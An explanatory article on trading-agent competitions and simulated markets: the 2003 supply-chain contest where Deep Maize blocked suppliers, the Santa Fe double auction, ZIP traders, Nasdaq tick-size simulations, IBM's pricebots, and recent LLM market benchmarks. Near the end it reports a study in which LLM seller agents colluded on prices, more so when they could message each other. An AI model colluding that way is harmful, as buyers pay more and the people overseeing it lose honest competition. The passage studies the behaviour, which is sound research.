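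Michigan's agent, Deep Maize, had little to gain from this kind of game. As Kiekintveld, Wellman and colleagues describe in *Distributed Feedback Control for Decision Making on Supply Chains*, it continually forecast customer demand, estimated the price at which supply would match that demand, and adjusted its buying and selling to keep its stock near a target. Good forecasts are of little use to an agent that has already bought its parts for the year. The team had noticed the first-day incentive in the rules but at first held back to avoid encouraging the others.

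### A request for 85,000 units

For the second semifinal the team changed its approach. On day 0, Deep Maize asked each supplier for 85,000 units of each component, or 170 days' production, by day 30. The supplier could not deliver that many in time, so it offered a choice between a partial delivery of up to 14,000 units on day 30 and the full quantity around day 172, and reserved the capacity until Deep Maize replied. A rival whose request came later in the queue could get only parts made after day 172.

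The next day Deep Maize accepted the partial delivery at the low price and turned down the rest. This freed the suppliers' capacity, but the low first-day prices were no longer available. In the final, RedAgent, from McGill University, placed substantial orders on the next two days at 82 per cent of the base price.

The block failed if rivals had already taken 50 days of a supplier's capacity, because the rest of the year was then too short to make 85,000 units. The organisers had also foreseen such requests, and an agent that refused offers lost priority with the supplier. The Michigan team accepted that penalty because most of its rivals bought so little after day 0.

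### Profits with and without blocking

The table gives the results for each round. The order figures are totals for all the agents in a game, averaged for each component from each supplier.

| Round | Deep Maize | Units ordered from day-0 requests | Average profit per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First semifinal, heat 1 | absent | 59,390 | $2.97 million |
| First semifinal, heat 2 | present, no blocking | 46,989 | −$3.05 million |
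| Second semifinal, heat 1 | blocking | 27,377 | $7.02 million |
| Second semifinal, heat 2 | absent | 70,744 | −$17.51 million |
| Final | blocking | 27,172 | $4.05 million |

In the second semifinal, agents in the heat without blocking committed about 64 per cent of the year's normal supply on the first day, compared with 25 per cent in the heat with blocking. Profits in the two heats differed by $24.53 million per agent, but the heats also had different agents and different customer demand, and the 64 per cent figure excludes a game in which one agent's connection failed. Early orders alone do not explain profits, since agents in heat 1 of the first semifinal ordered more than twice as much on the first day as the finalists did and still made money.

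When Estelle and colleagues pooled the semifinal and final games, agents averaged a profit of $3.97 million with blocking and a loss of $4.02 million without it. The difference was marginally significant because there were only about 50 games and profits varied widely. To adjust for demand, they fitted a line relating profit to demand in each group of games and averaged each line over the range of demand that the game's rules would produce. The adjusted averages were a profit of $5.20 million with blocking and a loss of $1.41 million without it.

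Deep Maize itself finished second in the final, behind RedAgent. Before it began blocking, it had come fourth in its heat.

### Why blocking also helped rivals

Blocking made parts more expensive but stopped agents from buying too many. Suppose the parts for a computer have a base price of $2,000, and six agents together commit on day 0 to buying parts for 1,500 computers a day at half price. Customers want only 840 computers a day and pay $1,500 for each. The agents spend $1.5 million a day and take in $1.26 million, so they lose $240,000 a day. If they had waited and bought only 840 sets of parts a day at $1,300 each, they would have made $168,000 a day.

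Even this example makes the early buyers look better off than they would be, because it holds the price of a computer constant. In practice, agents with surplus parts would cut their prices, since they have already committed to paying for the parts and any sale is better than none.

Blocking lowers profits when demand is high. If customers want 3,360 computers a day and pay $1,900 each, agents that bought 1,500 sets at $1,000 make $1.35 million a day, while agents that had to wait and pay $1,700 make only $300,000. Lines fitted to the tournament data show the same pattern, with blocking associated with higher profits when demand was low and lower profits in the games with the highest demand.

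### Game analysis from simulated payoffs

Too many things varied between tournament games to isolate the effect of blocking, so Estelle and colleagues ran their own simulations afterwards. They used two versions of Deep Maize, an aggressive one that ordered large quantities on day 0 and a baseline that treated day 0 like any other day. They ran every mix of the two at least 30 times and recorded each version's average profit, adjusted for demand. These averages form a payoff table for a game that is far too complex to solve from its rules.

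Let $A_k$ be the profit of an aggressive agent when $k$ of the six agents are aggressive, and $B_k$ the profit of a baseline agent in the same mix. The mix is a Nash equilibrium if neither kind of agent would gain by switching alone:

$$A_k \ge B_{k-1} \quad \text{and} \quad B_k \ge A_{k+1}.$$

Without blocking, only the mix with four aggressive agents and two baseline agents met both conditions. Each additional aggressive agent lowered the combined profit of all six by an average of $20.9 million. An agent could still gain by becoming aggressive because the loss fell on the others. If it gained $5 million by switching, for example, the other five would lose nearly $26 million in total.

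Estelle and colleagues also found an equilibrium in which all six agents choose at random with the same odds. In it, each agent is aggressive 82 per cent of the time and loses an average of $9.59 million.

With a blocking agent added, the number of aggressive agents no longer had a significant effect on total profit. There were now two mixed-strategy equilibria, in which agents choose between strategies at random. Agents almost never bought aggressively in the first and almost always did in the second, and average profits were $5.92 million and $7.01 million respectively. An agent could gain up to $10.6 million by choosing the better strategy without blocking, but less than $1 million with it, so agents had little incentive to race for components.

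When agents could also choose to block, every equilibrium without random choices had between one and three blockers. At least one agent could therefore expect blocking to increase its own profit as well as help the group.

These simulations give much cleaner evidence than the tournament, but about a narrower question. All the agents were versions of Deep Maize and had only two or three ways to buy. An agent with a different sales method, or one that adapted to being blocked, could change the equilibria.

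### New rules in 2004

For the 2004 contest, the organisers changed the suppliers' price formula, divided customers into market segments and introduced a charge for storage. Agents still bought heavily on day 0 in the qualifying round, so the organisers raised the storage charge fivefold. *An Analysis of the 2004 Supply Chain Management Trading Agent Competition* (Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and Wellman) reports that first-day orders still ended up 14 per cent higher than in 2003, excluding games with blocking.

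In *Empirical mechanism design*, Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2006) spent six months simulating 2,670 games to find out why higher storage charges had not stopped heavy early buying. Higher charges did reduce it, but not by enough. At the contest's average charge of 100 per cent a year, the simulations predicted that agents would still commit between a third and half of the year's supply on day 0. At 320 per cent, the prediction was still around a third, and agents almost always lost money. The researchers concluded that no reasonable storage charge would have been likely to work. One probable reason is that an agent could order everything on day 0 but spread the deliveries over the year, which kept its warehouse fairly empty.

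Blocking returned in the 2004 final, but Michigan's agent, Deep Maize, could not repeat its earlier tactic because the new formula made partial deliveries very expensive. Another agent, FreeAgent, blocked every component except processors, which make up about half the cost of a computer's parts, and bought its own processors cheaply on day 0. It later paid an average of 88 per cent of the base price for the other components, but still won, with an average profit of $10.28 million.

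Three rivals had a backup plan and placed large orders the next day. Deep Maize had bought most of its processors on day 0 and was then too selective about the price of the other parts. It finished each game with about 12,000 unsold processors, on average, and lost $5.12 million. Blocking had helped the field in 2003 partly because most finalists could adapt to it, but an agent that adapts badly can lose heavily.

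After the second contest, Collins led a larger revision. Suppliers now reserved about half of their future capacity for later orders, demanded a 10 per cent down payment, and gave worse terms to agents that requested much more than they bought. Collins and colleagues wrote in 2010 that these changes seemed to have ended the manipulation that had threatened the purpose of the game, although agents could still mislead one another with a few artificially low prices.

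### From a flawed game to real markets

A real supplier would be very unlikely to sell most of a year's output at half price to whoever asked first, or to reserve 170 days of production without a deposit for a company that had never bought anything. A real lender would also have stepped in sooner than the contest's bank, which let the agent with the failed connection lose $364 million in one game. The sizes of the profits and losses therefore apply only to the game, and Estelle and colleagues acknowledged that their results were hard to generalise.

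The incentive behind the race is more realistic. Hau Lee and colleagues had already described how buyers inflate their orders when they expect a shortage. Those buyers often cancel later, whereas most agents in the contest paid for what they ordered. Companies also have to choose between committing early at a good price and waiting to see what they need. Collins and colleagues cite Hewlett-Packard, which reported saving hundreds of millions of dollars on flash memory by combining different kinds of supply contract to manage this risk.

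Rival teams in the contest found the opportunity for themselves and kept pursuing it after the organisers changed the rules to stop them. A model built by one group could not show this. The teams' behaviour is good evidence that cheap early capacity can draw independent buyers into a costly race. It does not show how often real suppliers create such an opportunity, or that a buyer could safely block its competitors. In a real market, a large order placed only to keep parts from rivals might also be illegal.

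### Language models as buyers

Teams still write supply chain agents to compete in contests. *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (2026) describes a league in which agents run factories and negotiate with their suppliers and customers each simulated day. In its simpler track, the rules limit prices and quantities to small ranges, so agents can't place an order like Deep Maize's.

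LLM agents now compete for supplies in simulations too. In *Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026), 20 models ran shops that bid for a supplier's limited stock and resold it. The highest bidders got the goods and paid what they had bid. Agents could not bid more than the cash they held, which ruled out the borrowing that had financed the race in 2003.

Shops that met more of their customers' demand generally earned more (correlation 0.88). Zheng and colleagues argue that early success compounds, because a shop that gets stock in the first round can use the proceeds to bid in the next. The correlation alone does not prove this, since a capable model may simply bid and price well every time. OpenAI's o3 met the largest share of demand, but Gemini 2.5 Pro made nearly three times the profit while meeting about half as much demand. All the models dated from 2025 or earlier.

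In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), LLM agents running two farms, two roasters and two retailers competed and bargained with one another in a coffee trade simulated over 90 days. Unlike the suppliers of 2003, the farms set their own prices and could refuse an offer. Unroasted beans expired after 60 days and storage was limited, so a roaster could not buy a whole season's supply on the first day.

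Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the toughest buyer. Its offers averaged 15 per cent below the farms' asking prices, compared with 2 to 9 per cent for the other models. The farms rejected more of these offers but then lowered their asking prices, and Sonnet paid about $4 a kilogram while other models paid $5 to $7. Sugiura and colleagues note that most of this advantage came out of the farms' income, since the farms had only two roasters to sell to. Hard bargaining over coffee mainly moved money from one firm to another, whereas early buying in 2003 could make all six agents poorer.

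Each model played only three games as the roaster, and a lower-effort version of Sonnet ran the other five firms, so the prices might differ against other opponents. *ERPBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is designed to test whether rankings change with the competition. Its LLM agents handle buying, production and pricing in the same 100 business scenarios twice, first against fixed programs and then in a market shared by six LLM agents.

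## Trading programs in the Santa Fe double auction tournament

Agents in the 2003 contest lost money by ordering parts before they knew how many computers they could sell. In an earlier contest, which the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico began in March 1990, the most successful program made money by waiting. The programs traded imaginary "tokens" in a double auction and competed for real prizes. In a double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asks at the same time, and a trade occurs when a bid and an ask meet. Many stock and commodity exchanges work this way.

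### Measuring the gains from trade

Suppose four buyers each want one token and four sellers each have one. A buyer's value is the most it can pay without losing money, and a seller's cost is the least it can accept without losing money. Each trader knows only its own value or cost.

| Pair | Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Gain if they trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Second | 90 | 50 | 40 |
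| Third | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Fourth | 50 | 80 | −30 |

The first three pairs can gain 110 in total, and the fourth pair would lose money by trading. At a price of 65, only the first three buyers want to buy and only the first three sellers want to sell. Supply equals demand at any price between 60 and 70, and economists call such a price a competitive equilibrium.

Market efficiency is the share of all possible gains from trade that the traders realise. Suppose the fourth seller, whose cost is 80, sells early to the first buyer at 90. Both profit, and the trade creates a gain of 20, which the price only divides between them. The remaining traders can then add at most 70, when the first two sellers supply the second and third buyers. The total gain is 90 of a possible 110, an efficiency of 82 per cent, because the fourth seller has displaced a seller with a cost of 60.

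Ed (1992), in *'token exchange' market in Arizona*, forwarded an announcement that defined an individual trader's efficiency as its actual profit divided by the profit it would have earned if every trade had taken place at the equilibrium price. At the equilibrium price of 65, the first seller earns 25. If it sells at 75 instead, it earns 35, an efficiency of 140 per cent. A trader can exceed 100 per cent at another trader's expense, although the market as a whole cannot.

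### Thirty programs and $10,000

Richard Palmer, John Rust and John Miller designed the tournament to find out which strategies would earn the most, because the double auction was too complex for game theorists to solve. They also wondered whether a market of programs would stabilize or produce bubbles and crashes, a topical question after the stock market crash of 1987.

Economists, computer scientists, mathematicians and others submitted 30 programs. The organisers divided $10,000 among the entrants in proportion to their programs' trading profits, so a narrow winner earned little more than the runner-up. IBM supplied part of the money, according to the Santa Fe Institute's call for entries.

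The Santa Fe Institute's *Double Auction Tournament* (1989) sets out the rules with a worked example. Trading alternated between two kinds of step. In the first, any buyer could raise the best bid and any seller could undercut the best ask. In the second, only the traders holding the best bid and the best ask could act, and either could accept the other's price. The organisers modelled this restriction on AURORA, the Chicago Board of Trade's new computerised market. After a trade, both prices lapsed and bidding began again.

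In the example, a seller whose first token costs 100 begins by asking 410, while the best bid is 75. Neither side accepts. A rival then undercuts the seller with an ask of 330, and the best bid rises to 130. In the third round the seller lowers its ask to 250, again the best, and the best bid reaches 175, which the seller accepts for a profit of 75. If the buyer had accepted the ask instead, the seller would have made 150. Each side therefore prefers the other to accept, but a trader that waits may be outbid or undercut by a rival and make no trade.

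Miller, Palmer and Rust (1992) reported that prices typically converged to the competitive equilibrium and that allocations were nearly 100 per cent efficient. No program knew the others' costs or values, and the programs followed very different strategies. The programs coordinated well as a group, but some earned far more than others.

### Kaplan's waiting program

The economist Todd Kaplan wrote the winning program, a short set of rules. Rust, Miller and Palmer (1994) reported in *Characterizing effective trading strategies* that it significantly outperformed programs that forecast prices statistically or calculated an optimal bid. It did not learn, and it did not use the information traders were given about the distribution of token values. It needed little more than market prices, its own token values, the number of tokens it had left and the time remaining.

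Cliff (2008), in *Market-Based Systems*, gives the three conditions under which the program stopped waiting:

- The gap between the best bid and the best ask had become small.
- The best ask was below the lowest price of the previous trading period (for a buyer).
- The period was about to end.

Even then, it traded only if the deal would bring at least a minimum profit.

Suppose competing buyers have pushed the best bid up to 180 and competing sellers have brought the best ask down to 200. A buyer running Kaplan's program values the item at 230 and has not yet bid. It now bids 200, becoming the highest bidder. If the ask has not moved, the trade goes through at 200 whichever side accepts, and the program earns 30. The other traders' bids and asks revealed where a deal was possible, but the buyer who bid 180 gets nothing.

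The organisers had mentioned in their documentation that a trader might gain by waiting behind the leaders until a trade was close, but warned that this would require good knowledge of how the others behaved. Kaplan's program did not need that knowledge, because the narrowing gap between the best bid and the best offer was enough to signal that a trade was close.

The result is unlikely to be luck. Chen (2000), in *Toward an Agent-Based Computational Modeling of Bargaining Strategies in Double Auction Markets*, notes that the tournaments involved hundreds of thousands of games and that nearly all the top programs used fixed rules of thumb. But a program's ranking depends on which others enter, and Kaplan's profited from competing against many active bidders.

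### A market in which everyone waits

The organisers also ran evolutionary tournaments, in which profitable programs increased in number and replaced unprofitable ones. The weakest traders quickly disappeared. Their loss removes opponents that are easy to exploit, and it also threatens a program that relies on other traders' bids.

Chen explained that if traders copy the most profitable strategy, more and more of them will wait in the background, and the less profitable active bidders will leave. Eventually nobody makes the first move, so the market generates little information about prices and stops working efficiently, and waiting is no longer profitable either.

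The tournament's rules allowed only one trade in each buying and selling step, so trades would be lost if every program waited too long. Suppose four buyers and four sellers have four tokens each, and ten of the sixteen possible trades are worth making. If every program waits until four steps remain, at least six of those ten trades will not happen, however sensibly the programs then behave. They are also likely to make some of the wrong trades, because they have seen no earlier prices in that period.

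This is a coordination failure like the race for components in 2003, although the agents err in the opposite direction. Each program follows a rule that made money when few others used it. Chen argues for this version without measuring it, but later simulations support its premise. When researchers mixed Kaplan's program with other kinds of trader, market efficiency and price convergence depended on the proportions. But in a market of waiting traders, a newcomer has a reason to bid early, so imitation need not end with everybody waiting.

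### Random traders under a budget rule

The tournament did not show how much of the market's efficiency came from the programs' skill. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tested this by replacing human traders with programs that bid at random, without memory, forecasts or aims. When market rules barred the programs from buying above their value or selling below their cost, efficiency rose to nearly 100 per cent.

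The budget rule works partly by preventing trades at a loss, such as one between the fourth buyer and the fourth seller in the table. It also makes the right trades more likely. Let a buyer with value $v$ choose a bid at random between 0 and $v$, and let a seller with cost $c$ choose an ask at random between $c$ and a maximum price $M$. If $c < v < M$, the chance that the bid is at least as high as the ask is

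$$\frac{(v-c)^2}{2v(M-c)}.$$

With a maximum price of 120, the first buyer and the first seller have a 22.5 per cent chance of agreeing on any one attempt, while the first buyer and the fourth seller have a 5 per cent chance. Traders with the most to gain therefore tend to trade early, and the rest keep trying until no profitable trade remains.

Gode and Sunder concluded that a double auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure and does not depend on the traders' motives or intelligence. This helps explain why such a mixed collection of programs did so well together at Santa Fe. It also means that high market efficiency is poor evidence that any one agent trades well. An agent's owner cares about its profit, and many of the Santa Fe programs could easily exploit a random trader.

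### When random trading gives the wrong price

Gode and Sunder had also argued that market discipline alone would bring prices to equilibrium. Dave Cliff, then working with Hewlett-Packard, showed that their result depended partly on the markets they had chosen. In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed that random traders' average price can differ significantly from the equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric, and they used simple probability to predict the size of the error.

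In an extreme case, five sellers each have one token with a cost of 50, and three buyers each value a token at 100. Because there are more sellers than buyers, competition should push the price down to 50. But random sellers never ask less than 50 and usually ask more, so the average price must be higher. If the maximum price is 100 and a random bid exceeds a random ask, the ask averages about 67 and the bid about 83, and the trade takes place at either the ask or the bid.

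Every trade in this market creates a gain of 50, whatever the price and whichever seller makes it, so efficiency is 100 per cent as long as all three buyers eventually trade. Cliff's objection therefore does little to weaken the finding about efficiency. It concerns who gets the gains, since under random trading the sellers receive money that would have gone to the buyers under competition.

Cliff's alternative, called ZIP (for "zero intelligence plus"), adds a small amount of learning. Each trader keeps a profit margin. A seller with a cost of 50 and a margin of 40 per cent asks 70. If it sees a trade at 76, it raises its margin, because it could have charged more. If it still has something to sell and another seller has just traded at 60, or asked 65 without finding a buyer, it lowers its margin. Buyers apply similar rules in reverse.

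The size of the change depends on a target price $\tau$ near the last price observed and a learning rate $\beta$ between 0 and 1:

$$p_{\text{new}} = p + \beta(\tau - p).$$

With a learning rate of 0.25, the seller raises its price from 70 to 72, a quarter of the way to its target of 78, and its margin becomes 44 per cent. The full method also averages each change with earlier ones, so a single odd trade has little effect.

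In the market with five sellers and three buyers, sellers that fail to trade keep cutting their margins, which pushes prices towards 50. Cliff and Bruten tested groups of ZIP traders in simulated markets like those used in earlier experiments, and found that these traders behaved significantly more like people than the random traders had. They presented ZIP as showing that a trader needs slightly more intelligence than previously thought, not as a model of how people think.

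### People against programs

The Arizona Token Exchange was due to open in January 1993. People would connect over the internet and trade for cash against programs drawn from more than 30 strategies, including winners from the Santa Fe tournament. Their pay would depend on their individual efficiency, and they could lose money in a bad session. The organisers wanted to see whether people could learn to exploit patterns in the programs' trading. Kaplan's program performed well in experiments with human opponents.

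In a 2001 IBM experiment, people and newer programs traded in the same laboratory market. One program was a version of ZIP. The other, MGD, used recent trades to estimate the chance that each possible price would be accepted, multiplied that chance by the profit at that price, and chose the price with the highest result. For example, a seller with a cost of 50 might estimate a 90 per cent chance of selling at 60, 50 per cent at 70 and 30 per cent at 80. The expected profits are 9, 10 and 9, so it asks 70.

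In Cliff's account, both programs outperformed people, with average individual efficiencies of 1.030 for ZIP and 1.023 for MGD, compared with 0.876 for humans. People earned about 12 per cent less than they would have at the equilibrium price, and the programs earned slightly more. If the two groups had the same potential profit, the market as a whole realised only about 95 per cent of the possible gains, and no one earned most of the profit that people missed. Prices also stayed away from the equilibrium more consistently than in markets with only one kind of trader.

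Cliff acknowledged that there was too little data to tell whether ZIP, which he had designed, performed better than MGD, which had both the best and the worst scores. He also described the experiment as the first of its kind, although the Arizona exchange had set out to match people against programs eight years earlier. IBM's researchers expected the advantage to be worth billions of dollars a year in real markets, but the experiment could not establish that because real exchanges have professional traders, news and much larger sums at stake.

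Later contests between programs produced no consistent winner. IBM reported in 2002 that its new program GDX beat ZIP, but a 2007 doctoral thesis seemed to find the reverse. Another program, Adaptive-Aggressive, then beat GDX, and De Luca and Cliff (2011), in *Human-Agent Auction Interactions*, judged it the dominant strategy in new experiments with people. Cliff later ran more than 3.4 million simulated sessions for *Exhaustive Testing of Trader-agents in Realistically Dynamic Continuous Double Auction Markets*. Simpler strategies could routinely outperform Adaptive-Aggressive when supply and demand kept changing, so the best program in a fixed market is not necessarily the best in a changing one.

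### BiosGroup and Nasdaq's smaller price steps

The Nasdaq stock market was also worried about traders who profit from the prices other people post. In the late 1990s it was planning to reduce its tick size, the smallest possible price change, from a sixteenth of a dollar to one cent. It hired BiosGroup, a consulting firm in Santa Fe, to simulate the effects. Some of the simulated agents represented dealers, who post prices at which they will buy and sell, and others represented investors. Their strategies ranged from simple rules to methods that learned from experience.

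In BiosGroup's simulation, smaller price steps could widen the gap between the best bid and the best ask, although they might be expected to narrow it by letting traders undercut one another by smaller amounts. Prices could also become worse at reflecting what a share was worth. Both problems came from what the firm called parasitic strategies, which copied the best available price and improved it by one step.

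Kaplan's program depended on active bidders, much as parasitic traders in a stock market depend on dealers whose prices they can copy. Suppose a dealer researches a stock and bids $20.00 a share for 1,000 shares. A parasitic trader can outbid the dealer without doing the research, and must pay an extra $62.50 to do so if the minimum price increment is a sixteenth of a dollar, but only $10 if it is a cent. Dealers who keep losing trades this way have less reason to post good prices, which leaves parasitic traders with fewer good prices to copy.

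Nasdaq completed the change to cents in April 2001. The gap between bids and asks narrowed and small investors generally paid less to trade, so the simulation's most surprising warning did not come true for the market as a whole. But the behaviour behind the warning did appear. Fewer shares were on offer at the best price, and large investors complained that others got ahead of their orders by improving the price by a cent. Many split their orders into smaller pieces. Electronic trading was spreading and share prices were falling in the same years, so comparing the market before and after the change cannot isolate the effect of the smaller price step.

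BiosGroup's agents were more useful for warning that parasites might do harm than for forecasting how much harm they would do. That depended on how many traders would adopt the strategy and how dealers would respond, which nobody could know in advance.

### Language models as traders

A language model can play any of these roles if its prompt describes the role. Alejandro Lopez-Lira tested this in 2025 with a simulated stock market in which LLM agents posted bids and asks. The agents consistently followed the strategies in their prompts, whether as investors looking for underpriced shares or as dealers offering both to buy and to sell. Prices sometimes moved towards a share's underlying value and sometimes formed bubbles. One risk is that many traders may use the same model and respond alike to the same news, which would recreate the problem of a market full of copies.

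Also in 2025, Kushal Agrawal and colleagues had LLM agents act as sellers in a simulated double auction. The sellers colluded more when they could message each other. Their tendency to collude also varied with the model used and with pressure from supervisors, such as oversight or demands for quick results.

Market efficiency would be a weak test for such collusion. In the four-pair market at the start, suppose the first two sellers insist on 80 instead of 65 and persuade the third not to trade. The first two buyers still buy at that price. The sellers' combined profit rises from 45 to 70 and the buyers' falls from 65 to 30, but efficiency drops only from 100 to 91 per cent.

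## IBM's price-setting agents and their price wars

Most online shops post a price that the customer can only accept or refuse, whereas in a double auction buyers and sellers both name prices. In the late 1990s, a group at IBM Research studied what would happen if competing shops let software set their prices. The bookseller Books.com already did this. When a customer asked about a book, its agent looked up the price at Amazon, Barnes & Noble and Borders and charged slightly less than the lowest. Customers also had software, called shopbots, that compared dozens of offers within seconds.

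Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald (2000) brought the group's results together in *Dynamic pricing by software agents*. These results all come from calculation and simulation, not from real shops.

### Five sellers and three pricing rules

In the main model, five sellers offer the same product, such as a particular book, and it costs them nothing to make. A quarter of the buyers check one seller at random, a quarter compare two, and half use a shopbot to compare all five. Each buys from the cheapest seller they checked, unless the price is more than the product is worth to them. These values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a fraction $1-p$ of buyers will pay a price of $p$.

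The cheapest seller gets 65 per cent of the buyers: 50 per cent who compare all five sellers, 10 per cent who compare it with one other, and 5 per cent who check only its price. The most expensive seller gets only the 5 per cent who check no other price. A seller with share $s$ and price $p$ earns $s\,p(1-p)$ per buyer in the market, which for a given share is highest at a price of 0.5. If all five charged 0.5, as a cartel would, each would earn 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05.

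As long as sellers can change prices in small steps, no set of fixed prices is a Nash equilibrium. If all five sellers charge 0.5, any of them can more than triple its share by charging slightly less. If they all charge almost nothing, any of them can earn more by going back to 0.5 and selling only to buyers who don't compare prices. Kephart and colleagues therefore tested three rules for changing prices.

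The random rule draws each new price from a distribution that is an equilibrium if every seller uses it. Every price in the distribution must bring the same expected profit, because otherwise a seller would stop using the worse ones. Let $F$ be the chance that a given rival charges less than $p$. For these buyers, the method that Kephart and Greenwald (2001) set out in *Shopbot Economics* gives

$$\left[0.05 + 0.10(1-F) + 0.50(1-F)^4\right]p(1-p) = 0.0125.$$

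The bracketed term is the seller's expected share of buyers. It includes a fourth power because a seller wins the buyers who compare every seller only if all four rivals charge more. The right-hand side is what a seller earns by charging 0.5 to the 5 per cent of buyers who check no other seller. Solving the equation at $F = 0.5$ gives a median price of about 0.11.

The myopic rule uses information about how buyers shop and what each rival currently charges. It picks the price that would earn the seller the most if no rival reacted, which is usually just below a rival's price.

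A seller using the trial-step rule needs no information about buyers or rivals. It changes its price slightly and monitors its own profit. It keeps moving the price in the same direction while profit rises and reverses direction when profit falls.

### The floor of a price war

Five myopic sellers fought an endless price war, a run of mutual undercutting that ended in a sudden rise and began again. The buyers' habits determine how low the price goes. If the cheapest rival charges $p$, a seller that undercuts it by a tiny amount gets 65 per cent of the buyers. The seller could instead give up on those who compare and charge 0.5 to its remaining 5 per cent. Undercutting stops paying when the two profits are equal:

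$$0.65\,p(1-p) = 0.05 \times 0.25.$$

This gives $p(1-p) \approx 0.0192$, and so $p \approx 0.0196$.

Kephart and colleagues report the same floor, but in their text they give the undercutter's share as 80 per cent. That share does not fit their own figures and would lower the floor to 0.0159. It probably comes from an earlier version of the model. *Shopbots and Pricebots* (Greenwald and Kephart, 1999) describes that version, in which 75 per cent of buyers compared every seller and the rest checked only one, so the cheapest seller did get 80 per cent.

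When prices reach the floor, one seller raises its price to 0.5. The others follow as their turns come, until only one is still charging about 0.02, with 65 per cent of the buyers. That seller can raise its price to just below the others', keep its share and earn 13 times as much. The next seller to move undercuts it, and the price war starts again. In the 1999 version, where each cut was 0.002, sellers made more than 230 cuts between one jump and the next.

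Buyers gain less from these price wars than the term suggests. The price falls steadily from 0.5 to 0.02 in each cycle, so it averages about 0.26, well above most of the random sellers' prices. Myopic sellers earned 0.0337 each, while random sellers earned only 0.0129.

### Why the least informed sellers earned the most

Five trial-step sellers did better than either group, earning 0.0387 each, more than three quarters of what a cartel would earn. They tended to stop cutting prices early. Suppose the two cheapest sellers charge 0.30 and 0.33, and the one charging 0.33 tries 0.315. It is still more expensive than its rival, so it wins no buyers from it, and its profit falls by about 2 per cent. It then raises its price, and the cheaper seller can raise its own and still be the cheapest.

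Two trial-step sellers sometimes undercut each other in turn. But Greenwald and Kephart point out in a longer version of *Shopbots and Pricebots* that each is then the cheaper seller about half the time, so their market shares hardly change. Their profits fall because the price is falling, and this pushes both back towards higher prices.

Greenwald and Kephart call this tacit collusion, meaning that independent sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement. But the trial-step sellers cannot defend those prices. The table shows what one seller earns when the other four all use the same rule.

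| Rule of the single seller | Four random rivals | Four myopic rivals | Four trial-step rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0129 | 0.0119 | 0.0536 |
| Myopic | 0.0185 | 0.0337 | 0.0690 |
| Trial-step | 0.0134 | 0.0136 | 0.0387 |

When all five sellers set prices by trial steps, each earns 0.0387. If one switches to the myopic rule, it earns 0.0690, because it sees the others' prices and always charges just less than the lowest, while the other four drop to 0.0225 each. Any of them that reconsiders will switch too, and once all five have switched, each earns 0.0337, less than at the start. A seller that then went back to trial steps would earn only 0.0136. Kephart and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each gain by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did. The teams that raced for components in 2003 faced much the same dilemma.

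The myopic rule is the best reply in every column, even against sellers who follow the equilibrium distribution. That distribution is an equilibrium only if no seller sees a rival's price before choosing its own, and the myopic seller does. But the comparison covers only three rules, and the myopic rule requires detailed knowledge of the buyers, which real sellers would find hard to get. Kephart and colleagues thought that trial steps might sometimes be the only practical choice.

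### Sellers that learned to look ahead

A myopic seller never considers that its price cut will provoke another. To give sellers some foresight, the IBM group used Q-learning, a method by which an agent learns from trial and error the long-run value of each action in each situation. Here the situation is the rivals' current prices and the action is the seller's own next price. The agent estimates

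$$Q = \pi_0 + \gamma\pi_1 + \gamma^2\pi_2 + \dots,$$

where $\pi_0$ is the profit expected now, $\pi_1$ the profit one step later, and so on. The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.5, profit in the next step counts half as much as profit now.

Most of this work involved only two sellers. In that case, any buyer who compares prices sees both, so the cheaper seller gets 87.5 per cent of the buyers and the floor of a price war rises to 0.037. Two myopic sellers earned 0.0892 each.

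Against a myopic rival, the learner undercut in the usual way while prices were high. Once the rival's price fell below 0.196, the learner cut its own price straight to 0.037. The rival could no longer gain by undercutting, so it raised its price to 0.5, and the learner then undercut that price. The cut to 0.037 reduced the learner's profit by about three quarters for one move but avoided the worst part of the price war. The learner's average profit rose to 0.1089, and its rival's rose to 0.1076.

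When two learning sellers competed and gave enough weight to future profits, one of them ended each price war almost as soon as it began. It cut its price sharply, the other went back to 0.5, and no price fell below 0.44. Without any agreement, the sellers earned 0.1254 and 0.1171. An equal split of a cartel's profit would have given each 0.125, slightly less than the leading seller earned.

The learners never quite settled into these roles. A single Q-learner is guaranteed to find its best policy eventually if its environment behaves in a fixed way. When both sellers learn, each keeps changing the other's environment, so the guarantee no longer holds, as Sridharan and Tesauro note in *Multi-Agent Q-Learning and Regression Trees for Automated Pricing Decisions*.

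When the two learners gave little weight to future profits, they usually converged on a stable pair of matching policies. When they gave more, they approached the unequal arrangement, but their policies kept shifting slightly. Kephart and Tesauro (2000), in *Pseudo-Convergent Q-Learning by Competitive Pricebots*, traced this to a small error in the learners' estimates that more learning could not remove. Profits stayed high regardless, so the learners were still coordinating even though their policies had not converged.

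The size of the learner's table was a bigger obstacle. The table stored an estimate for every combination of prices. If each seller can choose among 100 prices, it has 10,000 entries for two sellers and 10 billion for five. In *Strategic Pricebot Dynamics*, Greenwald, Kephart and Tesauro found Q-learning superior to the three simpler rules but "impractically expensive". About twenty years later, researchers returned to the question of whether sellers' agents could learn to keep prices high.

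### A race to reprice

A myopic seller can also gain by repricing more often than its rivals. Greenwald and Kephart let one of five myopic sellers reprice five times as often as the rest, using the 1999 buyers. It earned 0.1111, and the others earned 0.0351 each. In a price war, the seller that repriced most recently has the lowest price. The fast seller made five of every nine price changes, so it held the lowest price about five ninths of the time.

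The advantage depends only on relative speed. If the other four also became five times faster, all five would be back to about 0.05 each, and they would also have paid for faster software. Each seller still has a reason to speed up, whatever the others do.

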